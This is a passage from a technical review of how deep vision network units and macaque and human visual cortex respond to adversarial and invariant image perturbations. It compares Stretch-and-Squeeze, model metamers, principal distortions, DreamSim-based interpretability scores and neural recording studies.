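The search favours images close to the original when β = 5 and distant ones when β = −5. If a unit's activation falls to half its peak at an LPIPS of 0.1 in one direction but only at 0.4 in another, the ratio of 4 means that the unit is much less sensitive to some changes than to others of the same LPIPS size.

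This ratio was large for units in the middle layers. In the layer just before the class scores, it averaged only 1.77, so activation fell at a fairly similar rate in every direction, as measured by LPIPS. If Wang and Ponce used the usual squared form of LPIPS, taking the square root would lower the ratio to about 1.3.

Searches that started from random images reached the same activation much farther from the original image than searches that started at the peak did. A unit can therefore respond strongly to several separate groups of images. The largest distance at which a response holds depends on whether the tester follows a continuous path from the original or accepts any image with the same activation.

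Both ends of the range depend on how good the search is. A better search might find a closer image that disrupts the response or a more distant one that preserves it.

### Stretch-and-Squeeze

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, present a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze that searches for both kinds of image. It does not need gradients, only the responses to images, so experimenters could in principle use it on biological neurons too. The reference is usually a synthetic image that excites the unit as strongly as possible. The method then looks for:

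- adversarial images, which stay close to the reference but change the unit's activation as much as possible;
- invariant images, which differ from the reference as much as possible but keep the activation nearly the same.

In each round, a generator turns 50 lists of 4,096 numbers into images, and the program measures their distances and activations. It ranks the images on both goals and uses the best 30% to choose the lists for the next round. The process runs for up to 500 rounds.

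The program ranks one image above another if it is better on both goals. It does not combine the goals into one score, so the experimenter does not have to decide how much distance is worth a given loss of activation. When searching for invariant images, for example, it ranks an image at distance 200 with a 20% drop in activation above one at distance 150 with a 30% drop. If no image in a group is better than another on both goals, the program puts those with the smallest drop first when searching for invariant images, and orders the group at random when searching for adversarial images.

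#### Results on 77 units

Tausani and colleagues tested 77 units in the last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet50, each of which gives the score for one class. They made ten adversarial and ten invariant images per unit, with these average results:

| | Adversarial images | Invariant images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop in activation | 111% | 34% |
| L2 distance from the reference | 72 | 271 |
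| Drop per unit of L2 | 1.5% | 0.13% |

A drop of more than 100% means that the activation became negative. A unit that started at 8 would end at about −0.9.

The drop per unit of L2, calculated here from the two averages, is about 12 times larger for the adversarial images. The same neurons are therefore much more sensitive to image changes in some directions than in others, which a single sensitivity score per neuron would not show.

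An image can count as "invariant" despite a 34% drop in activation because the synthetic reference excites the unit unusually strongly. Most of the invariant images still produced activations within the top 0.1% of those for natural photographs.

The changes in the adversarial images were clearly visible. An L2 distance of 72 is 24 times the usual ImageNet limit of 3 and corresponds to a typical change of about 47/255 per value. Tausani and colleagues attribute the size of the changes to the network's adversarial training and to their strict goal of silencing the unit instead of just changing the label. The generator may also have contributed, since it favours natural-looking images and probably cannot produce the faint patterns of an ordinary attack.

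The invariant images were farther from the reference in L2 distance than rotated, shifted or rescaled copies, and they preserved the activation much better than the most extreme of those copies. However, turning a pale background dark can make this distance very large without changing the object.

#### Measuring distance in deeper layers

Stretch-and-Squeeze can also measure the distance between images in the features of an earlier layer of the network. Tausani and colleagues compared the results of measuring distance in pixels, in a middle layer and in a late layer. When the program maximized distance in pixels, the invariant images differed from the reference mainly in brightness and contrast. With the middle layer, they differed mainly in texture and colour, and with the late layer, in viewpoint or the number of objects.

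Raw distances in different layers are not comparable, but each can be compared with the distance between two photographs of the same category, measured in the same way. In a test with photographs as references, the invariant images for the adversarially trained network were 2.0 times this distance from the reference in pixels, 1.8 times in the middle layer and 1.7 times in the late layer. Each of the three sets was therefore extreme by its own measure.

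Tausani and colleagues also tested 50 units in each of the two inner layers. The invariant images often kept one region recognizable and changed the rest, which revealed the part that mattered to the unit. This makes distances for inner units harder to interpret, because a unit cannot respond to pixels outside its receptive field, the area of the image that feeds into it. A large change there is not meaningful evidence of the unit's tolerance. Wang and Ponce dealt with this by masking the images to each unit's receptive field.

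#### The test with 25 people

Tausani and colleagues then asked 25 people to name the objects in invariant images made for class units in an ordinary ResNet50 and an adversarially trained one. Each image appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a short blank screen and a noise pattern, and participants chose among 12 categories. Each person classified 540 images, which also included natural photographs and the images that most excited the units.

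People recognized the invariant images from the adversarially trained network more often than those from the ordinary one. Recognition for the adversarially trained network was best when the program had maximized distance in pixels and worst when it had used the late layer, whereas the late layer gave the best recognition for the ordinary network.

Other networks showed a broadly similar pattern. These are the percentages of images that they classified correctly, where guessing would give 8.3%:

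| Layer used for distance | Images from the trained-for-robustness network, robust observers | Images from the ordinary network, robust observers | Images from the trained-for-robustness network, ordinary observers | Images from the ordinary network, ordinary observers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels | 93.6 | 22.4 | 84.3 | 39.7 |
| Middle | 85.7 | 25.6 | 72.2 | 47.6 |
| Late | 88.8 | 63.6 | 72.1 | 77.9 |

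With ordinary networks as observers, the advantage of adversarial training disappeared in the late layer, although the 5.8-point difference there is within the margin of error.

Testing only the most exciting images would have given a more favourable result, because people recognized those from the adversarially trained network about as well as natural photographs. A unit's most exciting image can thus be recognizable to people even when the unit also responds to images that they find hard to recognize.

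The test does not measure how different the invariant images looked from their references. People could recognize a cup in both pictures and still find the two cups very different.

### Model metamers

Metamers are physically different inputs that a system treats as the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for neural networks by changing random noise step by step until all the activations it produced in one layer closely matched those produced by a photograph. The activations in later layers then also matched, because those layers received nearly the same input.

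People sorted these images into 16 categories. With ordinary networks, people recognized fewer images as the matched layer got deeper, and their accuracy was close to chance for the last layers, even though the networks still classified the images correctly. Many of the images looked like noise. Networks trained without category labels gave similar results.

A low slope alone is not enough to show robustness. If a photograph and a noise-like image produce the same activations, the response change is zero and so is the slope, however different the images look. A unit that gives the same activation for every image would get a perfect score. A useful test also has to check that the unit responds when the content of the image changes.

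Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognize, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. But more robust networks did not consistently have more recognizable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognizability was 0.73, mostly because adversarially trained networks did better on both measures. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, yet one had much more recognizable metamers.

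The invariant images from Stretch-and-Squeeze preserve only the activation of one class unit, so they test something different from metamers. In the late layer of the adversarially trained ResNet50, Tausani and colleagues found that metamers were nearly identical to the original, at an average distance of 8. The invariant images were at an average distance of 406, which is greater than the average of 239 between two photographs of the same category.

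The same comparison is less convincing for the ordinary ResNet50. Its late-layer metamers had a distance of 357, not far below the 385 between two photographs. Either the search failed to match the activations closely, or the comparison measured distance at a different point in the network than the search had matched. A poor match could partly explain why robust observer networks recognized only 12% of these metamers, compared with 64% of the late-layer invariant images.

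*MAME* describes a newer approach that uses human feedback during the search for metamers, so people's judgments help decide which images to try next.

### Principal distortions

In *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) compare how sensitive different networks are to very small image changes. They define a layer's sensitivity to a perturbation δ as √(δᵀJᵀJδ), where J is now the Jacobian of the layer's activations. For a single unit, this reduces to |g · δ|, the size of the response change in the earlier approximation.

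Raw sensitivities are hard to compare between networks because some networks simply have larger activations. The method therefore uses two perturbations, u and v, and takes the logarithm of the ratio of a network's sensitivities to them. Here is an invented example:

| Network | Sensitivity to u | Sensitivity to v | Log of the ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 1 | 1.39 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 0 |
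| C | 1 | 4 | −1.39 |

B has the highest sensitivities, but it is equally sensitive to both perturbations, so its log ratio is zero. Multiplying all of its activations by ten would not change that ratio. The principal distortions are the pair u and v for which the log ratios vary most across the networks, so they show where the networks disagree. Experimenters need only these two perturbations per photograph, however many networks they compare.

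In tests on 100 photographs, AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured, high-contrast areas, while ResNet50 was more sensitive to changes in smooth areas. This difference remained after training on pictures with altered textures. When the comparison included adversarially trained versions, the principal distortions separated the networks by how they were trained rather than by architecture. Most layers of the ordinary networks were more sensitive to a noise-like pattern, while most layers of the adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth colour changes and shading around edges.

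These results suggest that measurements using LPIPS with an AlexNet backbone may be biased. If LPIPS shares AlexNet's weaker response to changes in smooth areas, it will assign those changes small distances, even though people easily see noise there. A ResNet50 unit that responds to such a change would then have a high slope per unit of LPIPS, partly because the distance was too small. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues did not test LPIPS, and the metric's normalization and learned weights might reduce the effect.

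Like other calculations based on J, these sensitivities may not hold for perturbations of ordinary size. The paper also includes no formal experiment with people, so it shows that the networks differ but not which is closer to human vision.

### Using DreamSim to predict how well people understand a unit

Researchers have also used a learned similarity metric to study units without perturbing any images. This work builds on an experiment in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) that measured how well people can tell what a unit responds to. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. The unit's human interpretability score is the share of correct answers, so guessing would give 0.5. The experiment covered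 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 answers.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the sets of strongly and weakly activating examples, and let s(q, E) be the average DreamSim similarity between a new image q and the images in a set. For each new image, the program calculates:

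Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

The task is easy if Δ is much higher for the strongly activating new image, q⁺, than for the weakly activating one, q⁻. The program converts the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]))

The machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 such tasks. The constant α sets how confident the choices are, and the researchers fitted it to human scores for 5% of the units.

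The reported value of α, 0.16, does not fit the printed formula. Cosine similarities range from −1 to 1, so the two Δ values can differ by at most 4 and p cannot exceed 0.66, yet some units scored 0.99. The program may divide by 0.16 instead of multiplying by it. With Δ values of 0.3 and −0.2, dividing gives p = 0.96, while multiplying gives 0.52.

The scores closely match human results, with a correlation of 0.80 across individual units and 0.98 for averages over whole networks. The estimated maximum across individual units was 0.82, because each unit had a limited number of answers. An earlier automated measure from *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) had agreed with people mainly on the early layers.

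Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also tested the score on units that people had not yet seen. They chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks and recruited 236 participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with a correlation of 0.85. This is stronger evidence than the original match, because they made the predictions before collecting the answers.

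They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have units that were less interpretable.

This is good evidence that DreamSim can capture what a unit's preferred images have in common, but it is little evidence of how robust the unit is. The task compares different photographs from the two extremes of the unit's activation range and doesn't measure how the unit responds when one of them changes slightly. A unit that responds most strongly to photographs of dogs would be easy to interpret, but it could still lose its activation when someone adds a faint pattern to one of those photographs.

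In practice, a unit's sensitivity to small perturbations does not seem closely tied to its interpretability. Guo and colleagues found that units in an ordinary ResNet50 are far more sensitive to small perturbations than units in an adversarially trained one. The human experiment included both kinds of ResNet50, but when participants saw natural photographs as examples, most differences in interpretability among the nine networks were not statistically significant. Interpretability also dropped sharply when the new images activated the units less extremely, so even a high interpretability score may not describe how a unit responds to most images.

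## Recordings from neurons in the visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, V1, is the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Many of its neurons respond to edges at a particular angle within a small part of the visual field. Neurons in area V4, further along the same pathway, respond to more complex features such as curves, textures and combinations of colours. The inferotemporal cortex (IT) comes last, and many of its neurons respond most strongly to particular kinds of object, such as faces or hands.

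Experimenters usually measure a neuron's response by counting its electrical spikes for about a tenth of a second after an image appears. One electrode often picks up a small cluster of neurons, so many results describe recording sites rather than single cells. Neurons are harder to test than artificial units because their responses to the same image vary between showings, nobody can calculate their gradients, and a monkey will look at only a limited number of images in a day.

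Most experiments therefore map tuning, recording how a response varies over a wide range of clearly different images. In a robustness test, researchers instead look for small changes that alter the response as much as possible. Two studies from 2026 applied learned metrics to recordings from neurons, both to map tuning. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) used LPIPS to space out the images shown to monkeys. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) used DreamSim to arrange images by similarity. Guo and colleagues ran a robustness test on neurons, but they measured the perturbations by L2.

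### Equal LPIPS steps around an optimized image

Wang and Ponce recorded from V1, V4 and the posterior part of IT in macaques. They used an image generator called BigGAN, which turns a list of 256 numbers into a realistic picture of an object. Half of the numbers determine the kind of object, and the other half determine features such as its size and viewing angle.

Each experiment began with a search for an image that excited one recording site. A program showed the monkey a batch of images for 100 milliseconds each, recorded the firing rates, and used them to choose the next batch. Wang and Ponce then explored the surroundings of the image where the search ended:

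1. They averaged the lists of numbers from the last batch and used the result as the centre.
2. They chose up to 20 directions, or axes, in which to change the numbers. These were eigenvectors of a matrix like JᵀJ, which describes how fast the picture changes as the generator's numbers change.
3. Along each axis, they searched on both sides for images at set LPIPS distances from the centre, from 0.16 to 0.40.
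4. They showed each image five to seven times and recorded the firing rate.

The third step matters because equal changes in the generator's numbers can alter the picture by very different amounts. If a site's response stayed flat along an axis, the site might tolerate that change, or the pictures might have been almost the same. Matching the LPIPS distances makes the second explanation less likely.

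Wang and Ponce ran 55 of these experiments and compared those in which the search had strongly increased the firing rate with those in which it had not:

| | After strong optimization | After weak optimization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Axes with significant tuning | 51.8% | 23.6% |
| Bell-shaped curves among these | 52% | 25% |
| Ramp-shaped curves among these | 12% | 36% |
| Mean LPIPS distance from centre to peak | 0.178 | 0.253 |

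The paper gives a total of 1,088 axes, but its two groups add up to 1,096, so the percentages are more reliable than the counts. The significance test would flag about 1% of axes by chance, and both groups showed far more tuning than that.

A bell-shaped curve peaks inside the tested range, while a ramp rises or falls across all of it. Wang and Ponce conclude that the shape depends on where the experiment starts. A successful search ends near a peak, so the response falls off in both directions. If the search stops on a slope, the response forms a ramp. This could explain why earlier reports disagreed. In *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* (2022), Wang and Ponce had found smooth, bell-shaped tuning around images that strongly activated neurons, while other researchers had reported ramps for neurons that respond to faces.

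The peak distances fit this account. Each axis had nine images, including the one at the centre. If the peak were equally likely to fall on any of them, its mean distance from the centre would be about 0.25. After weak optimization, the peaks were therefore no closer to the centre than expected by chance.

Up to 20 axes share the same recording site and central image, so counting each axis separately overstates the strength of the evidence. The true sample size is closer to 55, the number of experiments.

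#### How much depends on LPIPS

Some changes to the metric would not alter which curves are bells and which are ramps. Taking the square root of LPIPS would stretch the horizontal axis but keep the images in the same order, so a curve with its peak in the middle would still have one, though the mean peak distances would change. A metric that gave larger distances to the same images would also shorten the tested range, and a bell would become a ramp if its peak fell outside that range.

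Wang and Ponce did not test whether equal LPIPS steps look equally large to people or monkeys. Their LPIPS distance also covers the whole image, including the parts outside a neuron's receptive field. This is a particular problem in V1, where receptive fields are small.

The curves provide little evidence about robustness. Wang and Ponce left out steps of 0.08 because the changes were too subtle, so every altered image differed from the central one by at least 0.16. They also chose the axes by their effect on the image rather than on the neuron, so a much smaller change in some other direction might alter the response more.

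### Very different pictures, similar responses

In another experiment, Wang and Ponce ran two searches for the same recording site at once, one with BigGAN and one with DeePSim, a generator that tends to produce textures without whole objects. For one site in posterior IT, the DeePSim search ended with a brown curved surface and the BigGAN search with a bird-like creature on grass. The two sets of images produced similar firing rates. The bird's neck had a curved edge like the one in the DeePSim image, and the site may have been responding to that edge.

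LPIPS can also map where two images differ. For pairs of images from the same site, these maps showed concentrated patches of similarity but no strong resemblance overall. A small change in response despite such a large distance between the whole images is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since the site may just respond to one local feature.

A large change of colour can also leave a neuron's response unchanged. In their earlier work on level sets, Wang and Ponce describe a posterior IT neuron for which the search produced a reddish-pink round object. The images that kept the response at 80% of its maximum formed a loop around the peak. Along this loop, the object's colour passed through the whole range of hues while its shape stayed about the same. The neuron also responded strongly to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast.

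The choice of image space matters more in some areas than in others. This table shows how many of the paired searches significantly raised the firing rate:

| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The V1 sample is small, but the difference is striking. A space of realistic objects seems to be a poor place to look for images that excite a V1 neuron. DreamSim, which was trained partly on people's judgments of whole images, might have a similar problem.

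### DreamSim similarity and responses in V4

Karantzas and colleagues wanted to know whether a neuron's response to an image depends on the image's similarity both to one that excites the neuron and to one that suppresses it. They recorded from 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 while macaques looked at thousands of images. No monkey could look at enough images for the full analysis, so they built a digital twin of each neuron, a neural network fitted to the recordings to predict the neuron's response to new images.

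They kept only the twins whose predictions correlated above 0.4 with the neuron's average response to test images. This left 98% of the V1 neurons and 52% of the V4 neurons, which they then divided into two groups. Broadly responding neurons react to many images and usually fire at a moderate rate even when the screen is grey, so their activity can fall as well as rise. Selective neurons react strongly to only a few images.

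For each neuron, they used the twin to find the most and least activating images among 200,000 computer-generated scenes, each with one textured object against a textured background. These two extremes served as anchors. Every other image then got two coordinates, its DreamSim similarity to the most activating image (s₊) and to the least activating one (s₋). Finally, they fitted a linear formula to the predicted responses:

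response ≈ a + b·s₊ + c·s₋

If b is positive and c is negative, the response rises as an image becomes more like the exciting anchor and falls as it becomes more like the suppressing one. This table gives the share of the variance in the V4 responses that the formula explained, averaged over neurons:

| Neurons | Neuron's own anchors | Random images as anchors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadly responding | 23% | 4% |
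| Selective | 13% | 2% |

Replacing either anchor with a random image made the fit significantly worse for the broadly responding neurons. For the selective neurons, only replacing the most activating image had this effect. Karantzas and colleagues conclude that broadly responding neurons signal where an image lies between two different features.

An explained variance of 23% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48. This is substantial for only two coordinates, but most of the variation remains unexplained. DreamSim similarity to the two extremes is therefore a useful summary of V4 tuning, but it predicts the response to any particular image poorly.

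#### The weaker fit in V1

The formula explained less of the variance in V1 than in V4, even though the V1 twins predicted the recordings more accurately. Karantzas and colleagues attribute this to DreamSim, which captures features such as colour and texture better than the simpler features that matter in V1. If an edge in a picture tilts or moves slightly, a V1 neuron may respond very differently, while DreamSim may score the two versions as almost the same.

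The mismatch is only partial. For 293 of the 315 broadly responding V1 neurons, the ten most activating images were significantly more similar to one another, according to DreamSim, than to random images. The same was true of the least activating images for 281 neurons. DreamSim can therefore detect what the images at either extreme of a V1 neuron's response have in common, but it predicts intermediate responses less well. A metric that compares local edges might do better, but the study did not include one.

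### Could the digital twins inflate the fit?

The 200,000 responses in this analysis are predictions by the V4 twins, so the 23% applies to the twins and not to the neurons. The figure for the neurons would probably be lower. For example, a twin's predictions might have a correlation of 0.6 with the neuron's average responses. If the variation that the twin fails to predict is unrelated to the DreamSim coordinates, the formula's correlation with the neuron would be 0.48 × 0.6, or about 0.29, which corresponds to 8% of the variance.

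Another concern is that the twins and the metric may share features. The V4 twins take their features from an adversarially trained ResNet50, and only the final stage, which turns these features into a response, is fitted to the neuron. DreamSim uses different networks, so the comparison is less circular than measuring a classifier's robustness with its own features. But networks trained on large image collections often learn similar features, and some of the agreement could reflect this overlap rather than the properties of V4 neurons.

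The random anchors rule out the simplest version of this problem, in which almost any two DreamSim coordinates could predict a twin's responses. If that were the case, random images would have worked nearly as well as the neuron's own extremes.

Suppose a twin gives too much weight to a striped texture. Its most activating image will then be striped, DreamSim will rate other striped images as similar to it, and the twin will predict strong responses to them. The formula will fit well because the anchors and the predicted responses contain the same mistake. Random anchors would still do badly, so a poor fit with them does not rule out a narrow error like this one.

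The choice of images could make this worse. The anchors came from the same 200,000 scenes as the responses, and many of these scenes share similar textures. The fit might be weaker for photographs, which vary in many more ways, even though a formula with three constants cannot overfit so many images much in the ordinary sense.

Karantzas and colleagues checked the anchors in two other ways. They tested the extreme images on a second V4 model, which had a different architecture and learned its features from the recordings, and the images also ranked near the top and bottom of its range. Among the test images that the monkeys had seen, those with the highest and lowest predicted responses usually produced high and low recorded responses in broadly responding neurons.

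These checks make it unlikely that the anchors are just an artifact of ResNet50. But they cover only the extremes, and the 23% depends on all the images in between. Repeating the fit with the second model's predictions would be a better test, and using the recorded responses would be better still. Fitting the formula to artificial units with no connection to any neuron would also help. If DreamSim explained 20% of their variance too, the V4 result would be much less informative.

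Shared features could also explain part of the difference between V4 and V1. The V1 twins use an early layer of another network, ConvNeXt, and that layer's features probably have less in common with DreamSim's than a later ResNet50 layer's do. Early layers are used for V1 because they match it better, so this is compatible with Karantzas and colleagues' explanation. But the comparison cannot distinguish a mismatch between DreamSim and V1 neurons from one between DreamSim and the V1 twins.

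According to the journal eLife's assessment, the study by Karantzas and colleagues provides compelling evidence that many neurons have both a feature that excites them and one that suppresses them. That conclusion does not depend on the 23%. The journal was more cautious about *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, a related study that also combined recordings with image synthesis, and asked for more controls to test how far the results depended on modelling choices.

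DreamSim was also trained on human judgments, but the neurons were in macaques. Karantzas and colleagues argue that the two species have similar visual pathways and judge natural images similarly. They also say they use DreamSim only to organize images. They plan to replace it with a metric fitted to macaque responses. Such a metric would suit the neurons better, but it would not be an independent measure of how similar the images look.

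### Adversarial perturbations of IT neurons

Guo and colleagues tested how much a small perturbation can change a neuron's response. They recorded from 21 sites in IT and used the same normalized measure as for artificial units.

Because the researchers could not calculate a gradient for the neurons, they started with an adversarially trained ResNet50 as a model of the recording sites. They optimized perturbations against the model, showed the perturbed images to a monkey, and used the recorded responses to improve the model for the next day. Over the last five days of a six-day experiment, the change in response caused by perturbations of size 1 grew 2.7-fold.

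For perturbations of equal L2 size, the IT sites were about one tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. Guo and colleagues had expected neurons to be more robust than any current network.

The neurons could be even more sensitive than measured, because the attacks on them relied on an imperfect model, while the attacks on artificial units used the networks' exact gradients.

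The way Guo and colleagues handled noise also makes their estimate conservative. They counted a difference in spike count between the two showings as positive if it went in the direction the model had predicted and as negative if it did not, so random differences tend to cancel out and wrong predictions about the direction lower the estimate. Averaging absolute differences would have made noise look like sensitivity. If a perturbation had no effect but the spike count happened to differ by 5 between the two showings, sometimes up and sometimes down, the average absolute difference would still be 5.

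#### Small changes with large effects

Perturbations could also make a site respond to images that normally had little effect on it. One site responded weakly to pictures of dogs, but with a perturbation of size 2.5, they excited it about as much as pictures from the category it responded to most. A figure caption gives the average size needed across 17 sites as 4.0, but the text gives it as slightly over 2.5.

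At size 10, the perturbed images produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the sites' most effective categories. These images usually did not resemble those categories, so a neuron that seems to respond to one kind of object can respond just as strongly to a slightly altered picture of something else.

Guo and colleagues tested whether people could detect the smallest perturbations. They showed each of 50 online workers two images for 100 milliseconds each, 100 milliseconds apart, and asked whether the images were identical. With perturbations of size 1, the workers answered correctly 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People might do better if they saw the images for longer. Perturbations of size 2.5 were probably also hard to notice, judging by Laidlaw and colleagues' results for attacks on classifiers.

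L2 is still an imperfect way to compare neurons with networks, because each target has its own perturbations, which may not be equally visible. This is unlikely to explain the tenfold difference between IT and the ordinary ResNet50, but a different distance metric might reverse the small difference between IT and the adversarially trained networks. However, adversarially trained networks generated the perturbations for both sides of that second comparison, so the perturbations may have looked similar.

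If IT neurons are this sensitive, it is unclear why people and monkeys seem so hard to fool. Guo and colleagues suggest that primate vision may be less robust than it appears, or that the brain may correct errors by combining signals from many neurons. A perturbation that greatly changes the response at one site does not necessarily change what the animal sees.

### Models that predict brain responses

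In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) ran a similar test on models of the human brain. They used existing functional MRI scans of regions that respond strongly to faces, bodies or scenes. These scans track activity in voxels, small volumes of tissue that each contain many neurons. For each of 14 ordinary networks and several adversarially trained ones, they fitted a linear formula that predicted the voxels' responses from the network's features.

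The models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well but differed greatly in their sensitivity to perturbations. Models built on ordinary networks were highly sensitive even to perturbations with an L2 norm of 1, while those built on adversarially trained networks were much less sensitive. Results for L2 and L∞ budgets were very similar, with a correlation of 0.97 across voxels.

The 14 ordinary networks included a DreamSim model with a single backbone, so its features can predict brain responses to photographs and still be fragile. This fits Croce and colleagues' finding that small perturbations destroy DreamSim's agreement with human judgments.

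McNeal and Ratan Murty treat this fragility as evidence against a model, arguing that an image change too faint to see should not greatly change the brain's response. Guo and colleagues' results weaken that argument, since IT sites responded to very faint perturbations. Voxels may be steadier than individual sites because each voxel averages over many neurons. But McNeal and Ratan Murty recorded no brain responses to the perturbed images, so their study tests the models' robustness, not the brain's.

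The comparison of different models is more convincing because it does not depend on how the brain would respond. A perturbation designed for one ordinary model usually had little effect on another, and two such models were most sensitive to changes in almost unrelated directions. Even if both models predict a voxel's responses to photographs equally well, at most one can correctly predict which small change would affect the voxel most.

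Models built on adversarially trained networks were more consistent with one another. They needed larger perturbations to produce the same change in response, and those perturbations were easier to interpret. For example, perturbations targeting the region that responds to faces made the images look more or less like faces.

An earlier brain-imaging study, *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks* (2018), measured responses to adversarial images in the human visual cortex and used the network AlexNet to predict them. Models fitted to ordinary photographs predicted responses to recognizable pictures with adversarial perturbations better than responses to adversarial images that look like noise to people. A model that accurately predicts responses to photographs therefore may not do so for images made to fool a network.

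The same caution applies to digital twins. Karantzas and colleagues tested theirs on ordinary images and on images with extreme predicted responses, which is reasonable for mapping tuning. To use the twins in a robustness test, they would also have to show the animals slightly perturbed images and check that the recorded responses change as the twins predict.
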